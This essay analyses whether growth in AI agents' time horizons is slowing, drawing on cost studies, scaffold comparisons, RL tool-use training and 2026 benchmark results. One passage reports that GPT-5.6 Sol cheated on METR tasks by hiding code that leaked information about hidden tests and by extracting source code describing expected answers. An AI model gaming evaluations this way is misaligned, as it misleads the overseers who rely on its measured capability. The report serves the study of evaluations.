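In a 2026 reanalysis, Redwood Research compared costs in the way Greenblatt's distinction requires. It found that the cost ratio at each model's time horizon had not risen across successive frontier models, and that horizons still doubled about every three months with spending capped at 1/32 of human cost.

At the human wage Ord uses, that cap is $3.75 for a one-hour task and $30 for an eight-hour task. It excludes the expensive upper part of every curve in the table of hourly costs. The capped trend was about as fast as METR's trend since 2024. It should have been much slower if agents had reached longer horizons mainly by spending more in that upper range.

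Even under a cap, agents could have started far below 1/32 of human cost and used more of the allowance with each generation. The result on uncapped ratios makes that less likely. If the ratio at the frontier didn't rise, the 37-fold annual increase needed to explain the speed-up didn't happen.

The capped result is hard to reconcile with Ord's figures for OpenAI, in which o3 costs at least $40 an hour and so would always exceed the $3.75 cap. Either other companies' models kept the capped trend going, or o3 was much cheaper than METR's early price estimates implied, as Ord suspected.

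If computing gets cheaper, an agent can use more of it for each hour of human work and still cost the same fraction of a human wage. So even with a flat cost ratio, extra reasoning may have contributed to longer horizons without bringing agents closer to the limit, and it can keep contributing as long as prices keep falling.

### What more money buys from the same model

Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of spending more on an agent without changing the model. Both used research problems with continuous scores, so neither measures a time horizon directly.

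*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight machine-learning problems. A separate coding agent carried out the experiments so that the test didn't depend on the model's programming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing time, although the 95% interval runs from only slightly more efficient than the expert to more than four times as efficient. Including the experiments' computing costs, an attempt cost an average of $282 for the model and $9,123 for a human expert, a ratio of about 1/32.

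The researchers also made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments. It had to write at least 200,000 tokens or wait until the current experiment finished. This raised the total cost by 53% and made the model 1.38 times as efficient, equal to about 1.4 months of progress at the rate they measured for new models since December 2025. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so efficiency may not have improved.

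If every further 53% increase in cost brought another 1.4 months of progress, a developer relying on spending alone would have to raise costs nearly 40-fold a year to keep up with that rate. Starting from 1/32 of human cost, its costs would reach the human level in less than a year. Gains from new models didn't require such increases. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as the version of Opus 5.0 with extra thinking, which cost 42% more to run.

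The second study shows that extra money can also stop helping. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human starts to achieve more than the agent for the same money. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model the fastest. It interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to cut the training time by 1%.

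METR then ran six expensive attempts by agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve on it, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR estimated that the models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. At the $150 an hour METR assumed for contributors, $3,000 pays for about 20 hours of human work.

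METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. An agent may beat a human on a $1,000 budget, but running it twice doesn't double the gain if it has already found every improvement it can. Greenblatt's charts show this flattening, which limits how far a company could have raised performance by paying more. The older models made no progress at any budget METR tried, so the newer models' gains over them must have come from better models.

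These budgets are only rough measures of what the agents needed. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of computing time. Cheaper experiments would shift the agents' curves, but METR doubts they would much increase the largest improvement an agent could find.

### The falling price of a given ability

An ability that is too expensive when it first appears may become cheaper. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It objects that all the models in Ord's cost analysis were frontier models at release, so his data can't show how much cheaper the same performance became later.

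Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

Developers can lower the cost by training small models on the reasoning of large ones, and by training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better software and newer chips also make each token cheaper to generate.

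*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance fell by the same five- to tenfold a year on benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering. It also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Both can be true because the price of last year's performance can fall while the best available performance gets more expensive.

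If prices keep falling, an ability that is too expensive at release becomes affordable later. On Ord's figures, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as a human at its full horizon. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, the same ability would match human cost after five and a half to eight months and reach 1/32 of human cost after two to three years. Ord predicts that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend, but that would happen only if the cost ratio at release kept rising. If the ratio stayed constant, the delay would too, and affordable horizons would grow as fast as METR's.

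The decline in prices could slow. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable general agent, however well its developer trains it. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to be more brittle, and they do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the price of useful work may be falling more slowly than the benchmark figures suggest.

### Which account fits the evidence

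The cost data favour Greenblatt's account of the growth in time horizons. A rising cost ratio could have caused the speed-up only if it had risen enormously fast, and Redwood Research found no rise at the frontier. This is consistent with *TasteVal*, in which a leading agent in late 2026 was still about 30 times cheaper than the experts it outperformed, though on a different kind of task.

Ord's token data are better evidence about the arrival of reasoning models. His split covers a single step, from a model that answered fairly directly to one that could reason at length, and on short questions that step greatly increased spending per answer. Some of the jump in late 2024 may therefore have been a one-off gain from higher spending. The growth since then is much harder to explain this way, because spending would have had to keep rising relative to human cost.

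Most of this evidence comes from tasks that take a person hours. Rein expects costs to matter more as tasks get much longer, and METR's results on NanoGPT show that an agent can run out of useful things to try after spending a few thousand dollars. METR's headline horizons measure the best an agent can do at almost any price, so they alone wouldn't show whether the cost ratio at the frontier had begun to rise on tasks that take days or weeks.

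## Scaffold comparisons and tool-use training

METR measures a model and its scaffold together, so a better scaffold could have lengthened time horizons without any improvement in the model. Over the same period, companies were also training their models to run commands and edit files. The effects of this training look much like those of a better scaffold, but a tester can tell them apart by running one model in several scaffolds or several models in the same scaffold.

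### One model in two scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI sell scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, built around their own models. METR's scaffolds are general-purpose, and sceptics have suggested that the commercial ones would give longer time horizons. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then comparing the results with those from its own scaffolds.

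METR's own scaffold for Opus 4.5 was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes one action at a time. Claude Code's main loop is also simple, but it can start subagents, extra copies of the model that search the code or plan the next steps. For GPT-5, METR used Triframe, in which the model chooses among several proposed actions at each step. Codex is closer to ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Both commercial products also give the model much longer instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

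METR compared the horizons by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data at random many times and recalculating the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is roughly even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, METR's scaffold, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

The commercial scaffolds might have needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of eight million tokens per task, and its score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the time it reached that limit. METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

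Some of the failures came from working without a human. People usually check on Codex and Claude Code during a task, but METR's agents get no help. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

One limit of the test is that METR used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work better with the Codex scaffold, although the researcher doubted that switching would more than double the horizon. METR's versions of the commercial scaffolds also had minor flaws, and he thought small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, might help moderately.

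METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, partly fills the first of these gaps. METR estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold and below one hour in the Codex scaffold. Even a model from OpenAI's Codex line seems to have done worse in Codex, though the two figures come from slightly different sets of tasks and METR called the comparison preliminary.

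The scaffolds METR itself used matter more for the trend. ReAct is very similar to Modular, METR's earlier basic scaffold, so the loop around the model hardly changed between the early models and Opus 4.5, while the leading horizon rose from minutes to hours. METR built Triframe for o1-preview and used it for some later models, which could have raised points in the middle of the trend. But Triframe can't explain the height of the last point in the January 2026 data, which is Opus 4.5, because METR measured that model with ReAct.

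The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. A reply points out that METR had tested both. Both can be right, because a product that makes it easier for an engineer to direct and correct a model can transform the engineer's work without extending what the model does alone. But such gains would not appear in METR's time horizons, so they can't have caused the speed-up.

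### The effect of METR's change of software

For TH1.1, METR also switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. The move slightly changed the models' prompts and scaffolds. To measure the effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
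| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

When METR compared results task by task, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap in minutes, in favor of Inspect, but the difference was not significant. On the new tasks, o3 no longer did better in Vivaria, where its horizon was 116 minutes, compared with 119 in Inspect.

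Even small effects like these can change a trend's slope. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.0 times in Vivaria and 5.5 times in Inspect. Those models came out about 18 months apart, so the choice of software changes the growth rate by roughly a third of a doubling a year. METR measured a speed-up of 2.3 doublings a year.

### A case where the scaffold mattered a great deal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the goal and the rules by playing. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so an agent that learns a game slowly scores lower even if it finishes. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for one model in two scaffolds, which the organisation calls harnesses.

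With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
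| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. At maximum effort, the adapter run also cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard run. ARC Prize found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on games it solved in both harnesses at the same effort.

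Two months earlier, OpenAI had investigated why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

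OpenAI then ran the games with reasoning retained and compaction switched on. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and generated about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra support the explanation.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although TNW notes that only Astra's score came from the adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The new model therefore accounts for about 55 points of the 92-point gap, and the new harness for the other 37. Counting the harness's effect first would give the model an even larger share, because OpenAI's settings added 25 points to Sol on the public games.

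The gap isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% in the Strands scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands is reporting on its own product, so its claim deserves less weight than ARC Prize's figures.

### Why memory mattered more in the games

An agent playing a puzzle game relies mostly on what it has learned so far in the game. If it forgets that a switch moves a wall, it may not be able to tell from the screen. In a software task, much more of the agent's work is saved in files, so an agent that loses track of its plan can open the program, run the tests and see which ones fail.

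The games can also be long. ARC Prize quotes a note from frame 708 of one game, by which point an agent could have forgotten a great deal. Rein says agents take only 10 to 50 actions on METR's tasks, so they are less likely to lose something important from their history.

Compaction helped Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to do worse in a simple METR scaffold with automatic compaction than in METR's usual scaffold. METR had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold, so compaction itself may not be the reason. Still, managing a long history evidently wasn't the main obstacle on METR's tasks.

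Scoring also widens the difference. An agent that spends 20 extra actions rediscovering a rule loses points on ARC-AGI-3 but still succeeds on METR's tasks if it finishes within its budget.

The two comparisons also have different baselines. METR compared scaffolds that all let a model work reasonably well. ARC Prize deliberately made its Standard harness minimal to compare companies' models under the same conditions. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so removing it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% is therefore better evidence of how much a poorly suited scaffold can lower a model's score than of how much a clever one can raise it.

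This sort of gain is close to a one-off, because the setting that lets a model keep its reasoning can only be switched on once. But new limits can appear as tasks get longer, and agents working for days will produce histories that no present scaffold handles well.

A capable model can also do some of the scaffold's work itself. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. A developer might once have built such tools into the scaffold. Now that the model can write them, it is harder to separate improvements in the scaffold from improvements in the model.

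### How a model learns to use tools

Companies train agents in RL environments, which are practice settings with tasks that a program can grade. A software environment usually contains an isolated computer, some files, a written task and a set of tests. The model might have to fix a bug without being told where it is. An environment for general computer work may instead show screenshots and accept mouse clicks and typing, then check the result, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the right figure.

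In training, the model makes several attempts at the same task. In each one it issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, until it submits its work or runs out of budget. The tests then assign a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A common method compares each attempt with the average of its group:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

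Suppose three of eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.375, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.625 and each failing one has −0.375. Training makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If the model reads error messages more often in attempts that pass, training makes that habit more common, even though nobody wrote a rule rewarding it.

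The method is crude because one score covers a whole series of actions. A passing attempt may include several useless commands, and training rewards those too. Useful habits stand out only over many attempts on many tasks. The tests also have to measure the right thing, or the model learns shortcuts like the one Cursor had to detect.

### Gains from training on METR's kind of task

METR tests finished models, so its time horizons reflect tool-use training along with everything else a company has changed. Its results for OpenAI's Codex models still give a rough idea of what further training of this kind adds. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of the one-to-four-hour tasks in METR's original suite involved cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI had openly targeted both areas for its Codex models. A company could generate such tasks itself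 or buy them from suppliers such as Scale, Mercor and Surge.

METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 on the same suite. The gain was 18%, or about a quarter of a doubling, over three and a half months. At METR's rate since 2024, the horizon would have roughly doubled in that time. If targeted training were very effective on METR's tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max should have done much better than GPT-5.

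One pair of models is weak evidence. GPT-5 had probably already received a lot of similar training, so comparing it with its successor may show only what a further round adds. The result would be consistent with this training having produced large gains early and smaller ones later, or with its gains never having been very large.

### Whether tool use is learned once

The failures that Kwa and colleagues sorted by cause allow a rough estimate for one skill, knowing not to repeat an action that has already failed. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing at every step and can't recover. If a share s of its failures has one cause, removing that cause multiplies its horizon by

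1 / (1 − s)

| Agent | Cause of failure | Share of failures | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent | Repeating a failed action | 39% | 0.7 doublings |
| o1 | Repeating a failed action | 6% | 0.1 doublings |
| o1 | Abandoning the task too early | 50% | 1 doubling |

On these figures, models had already made most of the gain from avoiding repetition by the time of o1, and companies could not get that gain again by building more environments. The estimate comes from only about 30 failures per model. The gain would also be larger if other kinds of failure had fallen first, because repetition would then have made up more of the remaining failures.

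Writing commands in the right format should behave the same way. If 8% of an agent's steps fail because of bad commands and 2% fail for other reasons, eliminating the bad commands makes the horizon five times longer. After that, more practice at writing commands adds nothing, and the horizon can grow only if the other failures become rarer.

Skill at using tools also seems to carry over from one scaffold to another. Opus 4.5 did about as well in ReAct as in Claude Code, which Anthropic had optimised for its models. A company therefore doesn't have to teach basic tool use again for each new scaffold, which is another reason to expect the gain from teaching it to run out.

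Recovering from errors is different because it applies to every kind of mistake. If an agent makes a mistake on a share q of its steps and repairs a share r of those mistakes, it has a 50% chance of completing about

0.69 / (q × (1 − r)) steps

If an agent makes mistakes on 10% of steps, repairing half of them extends its horizon from seven steps to 14, and repairing three quarters extends it to 28. The horizon doubles each time the share of unrepaired mistakes halves, so better recovery can keep lengthening it long after the model has mastered the commands.

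But an agent has to notice a mistake before it can fix it, and noticing often takes knowledge of the subject. A model can learn a general habit of rerunning tests after a change, but it has to understand the program to realise that a passing test is checking the wrong thing. Later gains in recovering from mistakes therefore probably depend more on better models and harder training tasks than on practice with tools.

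OpenAI's internal data are consistent with this. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving systems. Agents that can monitor a training run can already run commands, so a lack of that ability presumably doesn't explain their lower success on the other tasks. The tasks may also differ in length, so the figures don't isolate the cause.

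OpenAI estimated that success on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Its models had been using tools for well over a year by 2026, so the increase probably didn't come from first learning to use them.

### How much of the speed-up this could explain

Better scaffolds explain very little of the speed-up in METR's data. The largest significant difference between METR's two systems was 0.6 doublings, for GPT-4o. Even if METR's setup had improved by that much between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, it would have added 0.3 doublings a year, about an eighth of the extra 2.3. The contribution is probably smaller, since METR used much the same basic loop at the start and end of the trend.

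Tool-use training could explain far more, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of RL in general. Companies teach tool use largely through RL, so the estimated 0.9 doublings from o1 to o3 already include the gain from any tool-use training OpenAI added between the two models. Counting that training separately would count the same gain twice.

To separate them, a company could train one copy of a base model by RL on maths alone and another on software environments, using the same amount of compute, then run both in ReAct on METR's tasks. If the maths-trained copy did much worse, much of the speed-up could be the one-off result of teaching models to act. If it did nearly as well, better reasoning would explain more of the increase in horizons, and tool use less. METR's comparisons of finished models can't distinguish between these explanations.

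## Slowdown forecasts checked against the 2026 record

Several forecasters predicted when the end of the RL catch-up would slow the growth of time horizons, and the results from 2026 allow a partial check.

### What the forecasters predicted

In May 2025, Epoch AI thought that progress in reasoning models might slow within about a year, once RL compute caught up with the largest training runs. The forecast would have been right if, from about mid-2026, RL compute grew only as fast as total training compute and the leading time horizon took longer to double. If RL compute growth slowed but the doubling time didn't lengthen, Epoch AI would have been right about compute but wrong about its effect on capabilities.

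A forum post written after METR's January 2026 release made a more specific forecast. Its best guess was that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to the old seven-month doubling time in 2027, though the post's chart shows the old rate returning by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. From that starting point, the leading horizon would reach about 22 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every 196.5 days, and about 124 hours if it doubled every 88.6 days. A gradual slowdown during the year should lead to a horizon between the two.

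Ord expected the slowdown later, with only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as he wrote in February in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of his essays. He thought companies could raise RL compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that. If RL compute kept growing as fast as it did from o1 to o3, those two increases would take eight months, until about October 2026.

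Ord also thought METR's horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference, which METR's test doesn't penalize. Continued fast growth in 2026 is compatible with his forecast. A clearly longer doubling time among models released in 2027 would confirm it, preferably measured with spending capped at a fixed fraction of human cost.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the time horizon for the end of the year without assuming that the fast trend would either last or end. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. By 5 March, she considered those numbers much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

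### A false alarm in 2025

METR's results already seemed to show a slowdown before 2026. METR measured o3's horizon at 92 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's at 162 minutes in November. That is 0.8 doublings in 217 days, or 266 days per doubling, slower than the trend since 2019. At that rate, the leading horizon would not have reached eight hours until January 2027.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. Using it as the endpoint instead shortens the doubling time since o3 to about 134 days. Opus 4.6 then passed eight hours in February 2026, eleven months earlier than forecast. A forecaster who declared in November that the RL boost was over would have been relying on OpenAI's release schedule alone.

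### METR's horizons in 2026

The next table compares METR's 2026 results with what the slow and fast doubling times would predict, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Model | Expected at 196.5 days per doubling | Expected at 88.6 days per doubling | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 7 hours | 10 hours | About 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (March) | 8 hours | 14 hours | At least 16 hours |
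| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | 11 hours | 28 hours | 11 to over 270 hours |

Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was above both predictions, but its interval includes both. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in an early version, is better evidence against a slowdown at the start of the year. Even the lower limit of its interval is twice the slow trend's prediction for March. The starting value may also be too high, because METR's March correction lowered recent horizons. A lower starting value would make later growth look even faster.

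GPT-5.6 Sol fits either forecast, depending on how METR (2026) scores the runs in which it cheated. Its horizon is about 11 hours if those runs count as failures, which matches the slow trend, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR also thinks that a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

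The other problem is that the tests have become too easy for the models. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as "now nearly saturated". When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond them. Estimating that length then depends on extrapolating the fitted curve from a few failures.

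When METR added Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Later models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours might both have been reported as "at least 16". By August, METR had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR says it publishes an estimate once a model is public and it is confident in the number. The old task suite therefore stopped giving usable results in about the spring of 2026, just before the possible slowdown described by Epoch AI would have begun.

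Kinniment and colleagues report in their November update that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. This is evidence against a plateau on tasks with checkable answers, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown to doubling every seven months, which is also exponential growth. Distinguishing the forecasts would require a doubling time for models released since mid-2026, with enough long tasks to measure it.

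### The 80% horizon

The 80% horizon seemed to support the slowdown forecasts for longer than the 50% horizon did. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread on METR's results, lists an 80% horizon of 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4, and 25 minutes for GPT-5. That is a 25% gain in almost four months, compared with about 50% on the old trend. The 80% horizon had still moved little when METR tested Opus 4.5, although the 50% horizon had tripled since o3.

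Some readers of METR's chart concluded that the 80% horizon had risen quickly while companies scaled up RL and had gone back to its earlier slope after o3. A commenter in the thread thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, which had the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. He couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's figure that year. None did, but Opus 4.6 reached about an hour in February 2026 and Mythos about three hours by May, roughly seven times GPT-5's figure. (In the version of the chart that the writer Ramez Naam uses, Mythos is at four hours.)

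The gap between the two horizons depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, an 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 4^(1/β)

A smaller β means a flatter curve and a wider gap. The ratio for o3 was 4.6, which corresponds to a β of about 0.9. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of 14 and a β of about 0.5. METR's fit still penalized steep curves at the time, which probably explains some of that gap. The rest may have been real, since a model can improve on long tasks while still occasionally failing short ones.

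The change of task suite complicates the comparison but doesn't invalidate it. METR measured the flat stretch entirely on the old suite, so the change can't have caused it. The later rise does span both suites. The 80% horizon went from 20 minutes for o3 on the old suite to three hours for Mythos on the new one, which is 3.2 doublings in about eleven months, or one every 106 days. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 55% longer on the new suite than on the old. If o3's 80% horizon would have risen by as much, the doubling time becomes 132 days, still much shorter than 196.5 days. The 80% horizon probably lagged behind for much of 2025 and then caught up, and a slowdown starting with o3 doesn't fit the later figures.

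### Capability indexes and cyber tasks

The ECI has the advantage that models did not reach the top of its range in 2026. In September, Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 in mid-September 2024 and rose by 14 points a year. Extending it to September 2026 gives about 165, almost exactly Astra's score, although Epoch AI had fitted the line only to models up to June. If growth had returned at the start of 2026 to 8.3 points a year, its rate before the 2024 break, the September record would have been about 161. All three models scored higher. A slowdown that began in the summer would have lowered the September record by only a point or two, too little to notice.

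OpenAI's own version of the index has risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference between 14 and 16.4 is weak evidence of acceleration, because OpenAI chose what to include and the period is short, but neither series shows a slowdown.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 130 days, and 16.4 points means every 111 days, while 8.3 points would mean every 220 days. The rule is based on models whose horizons METR could still measure, and nobody knows whether it holds for the newest ones.

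Results were similar on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, where the newest models in May 2026 were above the earlier trend. A program can check the outcomes of these tasks, as with most of the benchmarks in the ECI. Ord had warned that progress on benchmarks had become less representative of other abilities since companies began training on checkable tasks.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

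OpenAI's records of the work its researchers give to agents are one of the few data series that don't come from benchmarks. In September 2026, Naam interpreted the January to July figures as flat. If they had stayed flat, it would have been a serious sign that gains on METR's tasks no longer carried over to real work.

In November, OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method. It shows agents' estimated success rate rising between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. This is hard to describe as flat. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March.

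OpenAI's figures also give a crude estimate of the doubling time. In October, agents' success rate was 11 points lower on tasks that were twice as long. If it falls another 11 points at the next doubling, agents would complete about 24% of tasks of 8 to 16 hours, close to the 23% they managed in March on tasks of two to four hours. Task length at this low success rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, or every three and a half months.

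The estimate extends a line from only two points, so it may easily be far off. The Russian article also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers started giving agents harder work, and overstate it if they learned which jobs agents are good at.

Naam uses the same data to argue that progress is much slower than METR's chart suggests. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An estimate from ECI scores would put the OpenAI figure at almost nine hours, 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

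A constant 33-fold gap in level would leave the doubling time unchanged, so the size of the gap doesn't by itself indicate a slowdown. Naam's finding of slow growth is more relevant, but an 80% horizon is an awkward measure for delegated work. If one request in five were too vague to carry out, no agent could succeed 80% of the time at any task length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools, but he had to estimate how common these problems were. So OpenAI's data are better evidence that agents remain unreliable at real work than that their progress has slowed.

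A test at Epoch AI found a similar level of capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the institute's own tasks. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Calculating a growth rate would require results from the same test on older models.

### Whether pre-training took over

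No slowdown is visible, but the RL boost could still have faded if another source of growth sped up at the same time.

OpenAI has published evidence that pre-training progress did slow. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's internal figures for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large.

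So at OpenAI, pre-training may have contributed little while RL grew fastest, then started contributing again around when RL should have run out of easy growth. OpenAI credited the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. If better base models also make RL more productive, as the chess experiments suggest, the gains from pre-training and RL would be very hard to separate.

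Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of test text, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it splits text into tokens, which can shift the score. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern. Even if he is right, the figures cover only OpenAI, and Anthropic made the models with the longest measured horizons in early 2026.

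Pre-training would have had to improve a great deal to hide the whole loss. If growing RL compute had caused all of the speed-up, the end of the catch-up would slow growth by about 1.8 doublings a year. To offset this, the other sources together would have to rise from 1.9 to about 3.7 doublings a year. If RL caused only part of the speed-up, the other sources would have less to make up.

### Whether AI help with research took over

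AI systems that speed up research could also have replaced a fading RL boost. The main evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. That period falls almost entirely within the 2024–2025 speed-up, so Anthropic's index accelerated from a rate that the forecasters had expected to fall.

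Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research. The index rose by about 29 points a year in the later period, which implies about 15 a year before. If greater AI use accounts for 80% of the extra 14 points, the index would have risen by about 18 points a year without it. That is still slightly faster than before, so on these figures AI help didn't conceal a slowdown at Anthropic.

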